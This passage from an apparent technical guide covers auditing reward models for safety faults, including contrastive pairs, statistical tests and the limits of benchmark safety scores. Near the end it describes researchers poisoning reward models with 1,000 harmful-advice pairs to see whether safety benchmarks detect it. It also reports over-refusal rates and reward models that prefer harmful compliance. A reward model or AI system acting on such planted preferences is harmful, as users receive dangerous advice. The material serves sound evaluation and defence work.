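Removing suspect pairs is more cautious than swapping their labels. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) chose pairs to remove by training a sparse autoencoder on a reward model's internal activations. The reward models were trained on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. The researchers identified 32 safety-related features and scored each pair higher when the preferred response activated the safe features more, and the unsafe ones less, than the rejected response did. Removing a few low-scoring pairs improved the safety of a newly trained reward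 model. Swapping the labels of a few high-scoring pairs reduced safety but barely affected chat performance, so a reward model can perform well on chat and still have a serious safety fault. The method can use only distinctions that the reward model already represents, so it may miss kinds of harm that the model does not detect.

### Values inherited from the starting model

The preference data only adjusts a language model that already has tendencies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. Each reward model scored words as answers to 54 prompts that asked for the best or worst thing in the world in one word. The words came from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values.

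When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call a medium effect. They also appeared at the top of the rankings, the part a decoder uses. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models concerned communion and none concerned agency. For Llama-based models, 3.7 concerned communion and 2.3 concerned agency.

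The starting language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning. To compare them more directly, the researchers used the fact that two language models p₁ and p₂ define a reward of their own:

r(x, y) = β · log(p₂(y | x) / p₁(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

Tilting p₁ by this reward produces p₂. With Gemma as p₁ and Llama as p₂, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of the models the researchers tried, and the gap mostly grew with model size. They weighted these scores by the average of the two models' probabilities, because the raw ratio gave extreme values to words that neither model would write. An auditor could compare refusals and harmful answers this way, but the weighting would shrink the scores of rare responses, and a decoder can make those responses common.

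To separate the starting model's influence from that of the data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. Throughout training, they measured how the models scored every single-token response. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama- and Gemma-based models narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it. A third starting model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. A published pair of Llama- and Gemma-based reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a training method designed to preserve more of the starting model.

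Most of these differences don't bear directly on harm. A reward model that prefers "freedom" to "love" isn't necessarily more likely to reward instructions for a crime. The second dictionary is more relevant because it covers care and authority. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher, and Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. Only the difference in care reversed as expected when the prompt asked for the worst thing. A model that gives less weight to care might penalize harassment less, but one-word answers to abstract questions can't confirm this.

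The persistence of the differences is more relevant to harm. If it takes 100,000 general pairs to overcome a starting model's preference between common words, a few hundred pairs about one kind of harm may leave much of its original behaviour in place. The study did not test this, but it gives the auditor a reason to count the pairs in each harm category and to expect the starting model to have more influence where there are few.

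### What the auditor still cannot know

A reward model may not learn a fault in its training data. The features that Movva and colleagues found correlate with the annotators' choices but may not have caused them, and other datasets in the mixture may outweigh a bad one. The auditor has to score responses with the reward model to check whether it learned the fault.

A reward model may have harmful preferences even if an analysis of its training data finds none. Some preferences come from the starting model, and an analysis with 32 features will probably miss rare faults. The rarest feature reported for Arena appeared in 1% of pairs, while the harmful cluster in the worked example made up 0.2% of the base model's outputs. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, including coding questions, so the analysis may have lost requests for malicious code. The autoencoder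 was given only the responses, so it could fail to distinguish advice given to a safe prompt from the same advice given to a dangerous one. Harmful preferences learned from a narrow set of examples can also spread to prompts unlike those examples.

Many released reward models come without their full training data. The auditor can usually still identify the starting model and sometimes some of the public datasets. This is enough to suggest hypotheses but not to rule any out, because the unidentified data could contain any of the faults described here, so the auditor should test for all of them.

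## Testing with contrastive pairs

To test a suspected fault, the auditor scores a safe and a harmful response to the same prompt and checks which one gets the higher reward. One pair proves little, because any two responses differ in ways other than how harmful they are. The auditor needs many closely matched pairs, along with control pairs that measure how much the reward depends on style.

### Building the pairs

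The auditor first chooses prompts that could expose the fault. If the training data suggests that the reward model favours compliance with sexual requests, the set should include such requests and some benign questions on related subjects. Each prompt needs a safe and a harmful response. A refusal and a full answer usually differ in length, tone and format as well as in harm, so two answers that differ in a single passage are a closer match. For example, two answers to a question about a medicine could be the same except that one leaves out a dangerous interaction.

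| Comparison | What differs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and harmful answer | Harm, compliance and usually style | Whether the reward model puts compliance above safety |
| Safe answer and harmful answer | Harm, and as little else as possible | Whether the reward model detects the harm |
| Two safe answers | Length, format, tone or hedging | How much the reward depends on style |
| Two harmful answers | Length, format, tone or hedging | Whether style has the same effect on harmful text |

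The last two rows are the control pairs. In the first two, the ranking the auditor fixed at the start of the audit determines which response should win.

The auditor can take a harmful response from a labelled dataset and edit it until it is safe. Editing keeps the two texts similar, whereas generating them separately, as one study in the next section did, introduces other differences. Both texts should also come from the same language model or person. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found that the reward models score a text higher or lower for resembling the writing style of particular language models.

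Hedging needs the same care as length and format, because safe responses often sound less certain than harmful ones. When Fein and colleagues added an expression of doubt to correct answers on reasoning and knowledge questions, five reward models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. A cautious safe response could therefore lose to a confident harmful one even if the reward model gives full weight to the harm.

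Next, the harm judge labels both texts without seeing their rewards. The auditor drops or rewrites any pair in which the judge does not find exactly one harmful response. The reward model scores pairs only after this check, in the chat format its developers specify.

### Reporting the results

The main result is the harm preference rate, with an interval that reflects the number of pairs. If 16 of 200 pairs have a negative margin, the harm preference rate is 8%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 5% to 13%. If the 200 pairs are split equally among five categories and the reward model makes no mistakes in one of them, the upper limit for that category is still about 3 in 40, or 7.5%. Pairs built from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the test includes such pairs, the auditor should calculate the interval by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the rate many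 times on random resamples of the prompts, with all of a prompt's pairs kept together.

Very small margins may be numerical noise. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports that rescoring identical pairs with a different batch size (the number of texts a model processes at once) changed up to 4.3% of the verdicts on one dataset and up to 20% on another, where the responses differed only in a pronoun. The auditor can score everything twice and treat as ties any margins smaller than the typical difference between runs.

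Within one reward model, the margins measure the strength of each preference, which the harm preference rate leaves out. Tilting multiplies the odds of the harmful response over the safe one by exp(−margin/β), so a margin of −3 raises those odds far more than a margin of −0.1. The auditor should report the average margin for each category and the most negative margins, which an average can hide.

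Raw margins from different reward models are not comparable, because each model has its own scale. In an extreme case reported by Ghazaryan and Dönmez, changing the gender of a pronoun that referred to someone's occupation produced a reward difference averaging about 27 in size for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B. The gap arises because Eurus's rewards are spread over a much wider range, not because Eurus is thousands of times more biased. A difference of 1 would mean the same thing for every model if all developers used the Bradley–Terry formula and trained to the same degree of confidence, but they don't. ArmoRM, for instance, combines 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. The harm preference rate avoids the problem because it depends only on which response scores higher. An auditor who wants to compare the size of faults can divide each model's margins by the β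 planned for that model.

### When length looks like safety

Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for every word and a further 0.2 if the answer is harmful, perhaps because harmful answers are more direct. It gives these rewards:

| | 60 words | 160 words |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Harmful answer | 0.8 | 1.8 |

An auditor writes safe answers of 160 words, which explain the risks and suggest alternatives, and harmful answers of 60 words. The safe answer scores 0.8 higher in every pair, so the harm preference rate is zero. The control pair of two safe answers shows that the extra 100 words add 1.0 to the score, which is more than the 0.8 margin. At equal length, the safe answer scores 0.2 lower in every pair, so the harm preference rate is 100%. If the base model were equally likely to write either answer at the same length, a decoder with β = 0.5 would choose the harmful one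 about 60% of the time.

Length can also produce a false alarm. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school maths problems with normal and padded versions of the correct answers. The normal versions averaged about 180 words and the padded ones 477. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded, but several newer ones chose it less often. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. If the reward model in the example deducted 0.01 per word instead of adding it, the unmatched pairs would have a margin of −1.2, six times the real effect of harm.

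When exact matching is impossible, a logistic regression can separate the two effects:

log-odds that the safe response wins = a + b · (difference in length)

Here a is the preference when both responses are the same length. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used this correction on some of their pairs, and it barely changed the results. The correction works only if the safe response is longer in some pairs and shorter in others. If it is always much longer, the regression has to extrapolate to equal length.

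Control pairs can also be used to repair a reward model. Fein and colleagues computed the difference between a model's average activations on padded answers and on normal ones, then removed that direction from the activations whenever the model scored a text. This reduced the effect of length, and the same method reduced the penalty for hedging. It did not work well for flattery of the user or for the preference for certain models' styles, which seem to depend on more than one direction.

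### Twenty-seven models on safety and stereotypes

Ghazaryan and Dönmez show what a broad test with pairs can find. They converted five existing datasets:

- Gretel, a synthetic safety dataset, already had a safe and an unsafe response to each prompt.
- Moral Stories had two courses of action in the same situation, one of which broke a social norm. The researchers left the norm out of the prompt.
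- ETHICS had contrasts such as acceptable and unacceptable acts, or reasonable and unreasonable excuses.
- StereoSet had a sentence about a person with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an irrelevant continuation.
- WinoGender had sentences that differed only in whether a pronoun was male, female or neutral. Neither version is correct, so these pairs show only which way a model leans.

Of the 27 models, 16 were dedicated reward models. The other 11 were language models that developers had tuned directly on preferences. For these, the researchers used the reward implied by the models' probabilities. They closely studied five of the dedicated models, all of which scored high on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

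On Gretel's 1,183 test pairs, the five models chose the safe response 84% to 92% of the time, so their harm preference rates were 8% to 16%. The table gives the rate for each category.

| Category | Pairs | Skywork-8B | INF-ORM-70B | InternLM2-7B | ArmoRM-8B | Eurus-RM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 161 | 14.3% | 18.6% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| System risks | 225 | 9.8% | 17.8% | 16.9% | 16.0% | 22.2% |
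| Malicious use | 280 | 7.5% | 11.4% | 11.8% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Societal risks | 243 | 6.6% | 8.2% | 10.7% | 11.9% | 18.9% |
| Information hazards | 274 | 3.6% | 5.8% | 7.7% | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| All | 1,183 | 7.8% | 11.7% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 16.0% |

Discrimination was the weakest category for every model except InternLM2-7B, which did slightly worse on system risks, such as tampering with AI systems. With 161 pairs, a rate of 23.6% has a 95% interval of about 18% to 31%. Even with that uncertainty, the models did clearly worse on discrimination than on information hazards, but INF-ORM's difference of less than a point between discrimination and system risks is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

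Outside this group of five, some results were much worse. UltraRM-13B, a dedicated reward model, preferred the unsafe response in 68% of pairs. InternLM2-20B did so in 29%, although it ranked above the smaller InternLM2-7B on RewardBench.

Length or the wording of refusals may account for part of this accuracy, because the researchers did not apply their length corrections to the safety pairs. The labels also need checking. In the one Gretel pair the researchers print, the "unsafe" response tells a personal story and asks the user for contacts, but gives no usable help with anything harmful. A harm judge might well call it safe, and the pair would then drop out of an audit.

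### Opposite faults that cancel

The StereoSet results show how an average can hide a fault. Skywork-8B scored the stereotypical continuation above the anti-stereotypical one in 51% of pairs, which looks neutral, but the breakdown by subject does not look neutral.

| Subject of the stereotype | Pairs | Skywork-8B prefers the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
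| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

Twelve of the 16 dedicated reward models had a statistically significant preference for gender stereotypes, and none significantly preferred the opposite. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) also found stereotypes in seven earlier reward models, though the stereotypes varied by model.

Two tests of the same bias can disagree. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns on WinoGender, yet it preferred gender stereotypes on StereoSet more strongly than any of the other four models. WinoGender tests the choice between pronouns in a neutral sentence, while StereoSet tests the choice between claims about a person. An auditor should therefore test an important hypothesis with more than one kind of pair.

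The irrelevant continuations served as a control. A reward model should prefer a sentence that follows from the context to an irrelevant one, even if the relevant sentence contains a stereotype. Four of the five models did so in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes best, preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs. A decoder using such a model might avoid harm by returning irrelevant responses. But when the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B preferred the relevant sentence like the other models and lost its overall preference for anti-stereotypes.

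RewardBench scores predicted some of these results. Across the 24 models with published scores, the rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) was 0.67 with safety accuracy, or 0.70 for the 13 dedicated reward models alone, and 0.80 with average accuracy on safety, morality and ethics. The correlation was 0.56 for avoiding racial stereotypes and 0.52 for avoiding religious ones, but −0.37 for gender, which was not statistically significant. The correlations for race and religion disappeared when the researchers compared models built on the same family of starting models, so the starting model may explain them better than the benchmark score does. This fits Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit values from their starting models. A high rank therefore suggests better safety on average, but exceptions like InternLM2-20B are serious enough that an auditor should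 still test each model.

### How a badly posed pair creates a fault

On part of ETHICS, INF-ORM-70B seemed to prefer unacceptable acts to acceptable ones. The prompt was always a question about whether the following action was morally acceptable, and each "response" was a first-person account of an action. Neither account in a pair answers the question, so there is no clear reason for a reward model to score the acceptable one higher.

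The pairs were also flawed because the researchers had matched neighbouring entries in the dataset, and about half of these pairs joined unrelated stories. They rebuilt the set from short accounts that were nearly identical except for the moral difference. With the original question, INF-ORM's accuracy was 0.394, well below chance. When the prompt instead asked for a description of a morally acceptable action, its accuracy rose to 0.996, and the other four models reached at least 0.959.

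The harm preference rate thus fell from 61% to 0.4% without any change to the reward model or the responses. Before scoring, the auditor should read each pair as a conversation and check whether either response makes sense as a reply to the prompt. It also helps to repeat the test with two or three wordings of the prompt and to be suspicious of any fault that appears with only one.

The higher figure shows that INF-ORM can tell the two kinds of act apart, but not that it will favour acceptable conduct in use. The new prompt explicitly asked for acceptable conduct, so a model could score well by recognising which response followed the instruction. Users rarely ask a chatbot to be ethical, so testing whether the model rewards ethical responses anyway requires prompts like theirs.

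### Finding out why the safe response wins

A reward model can prefer the safe response for a reason unrelated to harm. Contrastive explanations test for this by making small edits to a pair of responses and scoring the pair again. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) developed them for reward models in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*.

The method uses 15 attributes, including harmlessness, helpfulness, verbosity and assertiveness. For each one, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response and rewrites the text around them to make the winning response worse on that attribute or the losing response better. The new text is called a counterfactual if the edit reverses the reward model's preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which editing that attribute reverses the preference.

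Jiang and colleagues used contrastive pairs to test three small reward models, only one of which was trained on the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF. On those pairs, edits affected its preferences most when they made the winning response more harmful, less evasive, less sensitive or less neutral. The method therefore detected a known difference in training, which is some evidence that it works.

In one example, a user asked about the owner of a phone number. Two of the reward models scored a response that kept the information private above one that tried to find the person, so both would have passed an ordinary pair test. The model without harmlessness training reversed its ranking when the private response was edited to be less polite, less assertive or less relevant, among other changes. The model with that training reversed its ranking only when the edits made the response less sensitive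 or less informative.

In another example, the prompt was about betting on illegal animal fights, and the better model correctly preferred a refusal. But it gave the refusal a higher reward when the text was edited to be disrespectful to the user or to include false information. It also gave the harmful response a higher reward when edits added detail about choosing a winner, and one edited version scored higher than the refusal. Two larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters, also preferred disrespectful edits.

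An edit to one attribute often changes others. Making an answer to a dangerous question more informative may also make it more harmful, so the harm judge has to label the edited text again. The flip rate also depends on how close the original scores were. An edit that lowers a reward by 1 reverses a margin of 0.5 but not a margin of 2, so the auditor should report the change in reward along with the flip rate.

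### Comparing style preferences with people's

Some style preferences are justified because people share them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested models and people on the same contrastive pairs to find the preferences that are not. It covered length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each.

Any pair made by editing may differ in more than the intended feature. A language model that rewrites a response to add jargon may also smooth its grammar or change its rhythm. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each response twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both versions contained the model's incidental changes. An auditor can do the same with harm by editing a harmful response to be safe, then restoring the harmful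 passage and comparing the two edited versions.

Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models. The models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. Disagreement was lowest for list formatting, at about 15%, because people liked lists too, although the models strongly favoured them. When only one of two responses in the models' training data had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

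None of these pairs involved harm, but they suggest that a reward model could score a vague or jargon-filled harmful answer higher than people would.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing response had an unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. But disagreement over lists and flattery rose slightly, because the models had not overvalued those features to begin with. A developer should check that a model prefers a feature more than people do before training against it.

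### Testing whether a preference survives rewording

A correct preference may be fragile. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much ten kinds of change to the text weaken a reward model's preferences, and tested whether the weakening could be due to chance. Five changes affect the prompt: emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. The other five affect the responses: greater length, structured layout, synonyms, translation, and translation with structured layout.

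Each pair's margin is converted into the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins. The drop for a pair is this probability before the change minus the probability after it. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops.

The significance test estimates how often a drop this consistent would arise by chance. If the change had no systematic effect, each pair's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore runs B rounds, randomly flipping the signs of the differences in each, and counts the number of rounds, c, in which the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

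Running many tests produces false alarms. With ten kinds of change and five harm categories, an auditor would run 50 tests and expect two or three p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the reward model had no weakness. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of false alarms among the reported faults. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with a limit of 0.05 · k / (number of tests), and reports every result up to the last one that falls within its limit. Suppose the four smallest p-values from ten tests are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1. The first three fall below their limits of 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015, but the fourth exceeds its limit of 0.020, so the auditor reports three faults. Zang and colleagues use a version that adjusts the limits for each group of changes according to how many real effects the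 group seems to contain.

In an audit of 26 reward models, translation significantly weakened the preferences of 22 models on ordinary chat, synonyms did so for 20, and greater length did so for only four. Preferences were fairly stable for maths and code but much less so for chat and safety. A reward model that passes an English safety test may therefore be less reliable in other languages. If the product's users write in other languages, an auditor should translate some of the pairs into those languages.

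The researchers also trained language models with ten of the reward models, once on clean text and once on altered text. The more fragile the reward model, the worse the language model trained on altered text did against the one trained on clean text, with a rank correlation of −0.881. But the researchers had chosen five robust and five fragile reward models, which tends to inflate a correlation, and they measured the quality of chat responses rather than harm.

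The test is useful in an audit mainly because it detects a weakness before any preference reverses. It has two limits. A drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 may be highly significant even though the safe response still wins every time, so the auditor should also report the harm preference rate after each change. Converting margins to probabilities also brings back the problem of scale. If a reward model has very large margins, the probabilities stay close to 1, and large changes in reward may barely change them.

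### Pairs that the base model would never write

The main weakness of contrastive pairs is that they may not resemble anything the base model produces. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial edits may not cover the variety of natural phrasing. The problem is worse for a decoder, because its harm rate depends on how probable each harmful response is under the base model, which an auditor's chosen pairs don't measure.

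In the opening example, harmful outputs formed an ordinary group with low rewards and a rare cluster with high ones. Suppose an auditor writes 200 pairs whose harmful responses all resemble the ordinary group. Every margin is +1, the harm preference rate is zero, and the upper end of its 95% interval is about 2%. Yet at β = 0.5 the decoder returns harmful outputs 45% of the time, almost all of them from the cluster. The interval does not reflect this because it applies only to harmful responses like those in the auditor's pairs.

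Contrastive pairs can also overstate a risk. A carefully worded harmful response may win every comparison, but best-of-N with a moderate N won't return it if the base model would practically never produce it or anything like it. To spot such cases, the auditor can calculate the base model's per-token probability for each written response and compare it with that of the model's own outputs of similar length. The auditor can also take the harmful half of each pair from the base model's outputs and edit it only as much as needed to make a safe version. This keeps the pairs realistic, but it limits the test to harm that the auditor has already found.

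## Reading the safety subsets of reward-model benchmarks

Public benchmarks supply pairs that others have already written and checked, and their leaderboards let an auditor compare a reward model with dozens of others. Even RewardBench 2, the most demanding of the four benchmarks covered here, takes only about eight minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The results are harder to interpret, because a benchmark usually combines the results from all its safety prompts into one score, and two reward models with opposite faults can get the same score.

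### RewardBench and the model that always refuses

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Newer benchmarks have largely replaced it, but developers still cite its scores. The safety section has 740 prompts, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. The reward model earns a point when it scores the chosen one higher, so guessing gives 50%.

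The chosen response is a refusal on 490 of the prompts and an answer on the other 250. Those 250 come from XSTest, which tests for excessive caution using harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

A reward model that always scores a refusal above an answer would be right on 490 of 740 prompts, or 66%. The table compares this hypothetical model with three real ones that Lambert and colleagues tested.

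| Subset | Prompts | Always prefers refusal | StableLM 2 12B | Tulu 2 70B | UltraRM-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 100% | 93.0% | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| Offensive requests | 100 | 100% | 95.0% | 89.0% | 21.0% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | 100% | 91.6% | 85.7% | 66.2% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | 100% | 78.7% | 70.6% | 37.5% |
| XSTest, should respond | 250 | 0% | 56.8% | 90.4% | 94.8% |
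| Average weighted by prompts | 740 | 66.2% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 58.0% |
| Published average | | | 82.6% | 83.9% | 54.3% |

The always-refuse model clearly fails on the "should respond" row. That row also separates StableLM from Tulu, whose published averages are only 1.3 points apart. StableLM prefers the refusal on 43% of the harmless prompts and Tulu on 10%. StableLM does better on the prompts that call for refusal. If every rejected response there counts as harmful, its harm preference rate is 11% and Tulu's is 19%. Unlike StableLM, UltraRM almost always prefers the answer to the refusal, and its harm preference rate is 61%.

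The last two rows differ because the published averages match the published prompt counts only if the two XSTest subsets swap weights, so that the 154 "should refuse" prompts count as 250 and the 250 "should respond" prompts as 154. With those weights, the always-refuse model would score 79%, above several real models. An auditor who finds an old RewardBench safety score should therefore look up the five subset scores and use them to calculate the harm preference rate on the 490 prompts and the over-refusal rate on the 250.

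### RM-Bench and the effect of style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that varies the style of both responses. Its safety section has 284 prompts that call for refusal and 157 that call for an answer, many of them from the same sources as RewardBench's. GPT-4o wrote the refusals of harmful requests, and a version of Llama with its safety training removed wrote the harmful responses. For the harmless prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the answers and the refusals, with an instruction to be overcautious when writing the refusals.

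Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and lists. The reward model compares every version of the chosen response with every version of the rejected one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy covers the three comparisons where the chosen response is more elaborate, "normal" accuracy covers the three where the styles match, and "hard" accuracy covers the three where the rejected response is more elaborate.

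The safety score is the unweighted average of the two halves, as the published sub-scores confirm, so a model that always prefers refusals gets 50%. This is fairer than RewardBench's weighting, but the average can still mislead. The next table shows four language models tuned from the same starting model on different preference datasets, scored by the reward implied by their probabilities. The harm preference rates come from the prompts that call for refusal.

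| Preference data | Harm preference rate, refusal more elaborate | Same style | Harmful response more elaborate | Over-refusal rate, same style | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10% | 4% | 2% | 41% | 76.5% |
| Nectar | 3% | 15% | 61% | 10% | 73.8% |
| StackExchange | 10% | 24% | 50% | 28% | 69.0% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 36% | 70% | 90% | 6% | 62.3% |

The HH-RLHF and Nectar models have similar safety scores but very different faults. The HH-RLHF model favours refusals too readily, while the Nectar model usually detects harm when the styles match but gets most comparisons wrong when the harmful response is longer or better formatted. The Nectar model's fault is more worrying for a decoder, because language models tend to write short refusals and long, well-organised answers. If the auditor can look at only one column, the one for more elaborate harmful responses is closest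 to the conditions in decoding.

The Arena model scores harmful responses above refusals most of the time, even when both are written in the same style. This agrees with what Movva and colleagues found in Arena votes.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well a language model trained with it performs on mathematics, code and safety. Across four reward models, the correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. Neither correlation was statistically significant at the usual threshold, and four reward models are too few to settle the question.

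### RMB and comparisons with more than two responses

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on more than 49 scenarios, divided into helpfulness and harmlessness. It uses lists of responses as well as ordinary pairs, because a decoder seldom chooses between just two responses. In the list test, the reward model succeeds only if it scores the best response above every other response (*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, 2025).

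A longer list is more likely to expose a reward model that overrates a rare kind of harmful response. In the worked example from the opening section, a tenth of the harmful outputs belong to a cluster that scores above the safe ones, so the model passes 90% of pair tests. If each list has one safe response and three randomly drawn harmful ones, the model passes only when none of the three comes from the cluster, which happens 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time.

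A language model judged which responses in RMB were better, so a high harmlessness score means the reward model usually agrees with that judge, which may share its errors. The auditor can have people relabel a sample of the harmlessness lists, starting with those where the reward model and the judge agree by a wide margin.

### What RewardBench 2 counts as a safe response

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also uses lists of responses. Its safety section has 450 prompts, each with one response that declines the request and three that comply. The reward model must score the refusal above all three compliant responses, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

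Most recent language models correctly refused the requests, so collecting compliant responses took some work. Malik and colleagues drew on a wide pool of models, including old, small and deliberately unsafe ones. They also got ordinary models to comply by making a simple change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They used GPT-4o to judge compliance against separate criteria for each type of request, then checked every item by hand.

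The prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a language model should decline. Malik and colleagues left out four of its categories because developers disagree about the right behaviour:

- subjective matters;
- requests beyond a model's technical means, such as handling images;
- questions too vague to answer;
- requests that treat the model as a person.

Most of these have little to do with harm, but an auditor working on a companion chatbot would want to test the last one separately.

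The remaining labels reflect one policy, and the auditor's policy may differ. The researchers' printed safety example asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo machine, and the response labelled correct refuses on health grounds. A careful answer would be acceptable in many products. In other items, the "bad" response is harmless in practice. For requests about private individuals, the researchers told the models to make up the details, so a reward model that prefers such a response favours compliance but not the disclosure of real information.

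A more serious limit is that RewardBench 2 can't detect over-refusal. The declining response is always the correct one, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100%. The same model would score 66% on RewardBench and 50% on RM-Bench. The auditor should therefore report the RewardBench 2 safety score together with RM-Bench's "should respond" accuracy or the results on the audit's own benign prompts.

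### How to read scores near the top

The four best safety scores in Malik and colleagues' results were 96.9% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, 96.7% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 96.4% for INF-ORM-70B and 95.8% for QRM-Gemma-2-27B. On 450 prompts, these correspond to 14, 15, 16 and 19 errors. The ranking among these models means very little, because the first and fourth differ by only five errors and the 95% interval for INF-ORM's error rate alone runs from about 2% to 6%.

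An error on a list also differs from an error on a pair, because the reward model fails a list item if at least one of the three harmful responses scores higher than the safe one. Its harm preference rate on the underlying pairs is therefore between a third of the error rate and the full error rate. For INF-ORM, that is between 1.2% and 3.6%.

High scores on several benchmarks are weaker evidence than they look. RewardBench and RM-Bench share sources for their safety prompts, so a model that does well on one should do well on the other. Developers may also have tuned their models to the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed more closely for reward models they had trained themselves, without tuning to either version, than for other developers' models. They take this as a possible sign that other developers tuned to the original.

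A benchmark can also overstate how well a reward model will perform with a particular base model. Malik and colleagues had reward models score the outputs of eight language models on 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank outputs from their own starting model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. If the decoder's base model belongs to the same family as the reward model, its harmful outputs may therefore get a small bonus. Most of the benchmark's harmful responses would not get this bonus, because they were written by a mixture of models.

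### Whether the scores predict a decoder's results

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict results in best-of-N sampling. They drew 16 responses to each prompt from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT and had each of 113 reward models pick the best. The prompts came from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Across the reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score and the average result on the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87.

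This is good evidence that the benchmark helps in choosing a reward model for a decoder, but only for answer quality, because none of the seven tests measured harm. The correlation also comes from a fairly weak base model, which the researchers chose because stronger ones got most answers right and left little room for the reward model to improve the results. And a harmful cluster with a base probability of 0.2% would appear in only about 3% of sets of 16 draws.

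The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. Its average score before training was 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine with the same origin as the language model and matching training prompts | 50 to 69 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
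| Three poor ones of the same kind | 6 to 42 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Five with a different origin or different training prompts | 66 to 73 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Very poor reward models did damage in training, but above a benchmark score of about 50, a higher score made almost no difference. The reward model with the highest score barely improved the language model in training, yet it gave the best result of the 17 reward models when used for best-of-N sampling. A poor result in someone's training run is therefore not a good reason for an auditor to discount a reward model's benchmark score.

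### A harmful reward model with a good safety score

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* gives the clearest warning about safety scores. The researchers trained two leading reward models, the Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, a little further on 1,000 pairs in which the preferred response was harmful advice. All the pairs came from one domain, either medicine or finance. The researchers then tested whether the preference for harm had spread to other subjects and whether RewardBench 2 would detect it.

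The pairs were designed so that only the soundness of the advice would matter. Each prompt was an everyday request for advice that stated no plan or belief, so the harmful response could not score higher by agreeing with the user. Half of the harmful responses recommended something dangerous, and the other half discouraged the user from doing something necessary. A language model wrote the harmful responses first and the sound ones in a separate pass, because writing both together might have introduced a consistent difference in style that a reward model could learn instead of the content.

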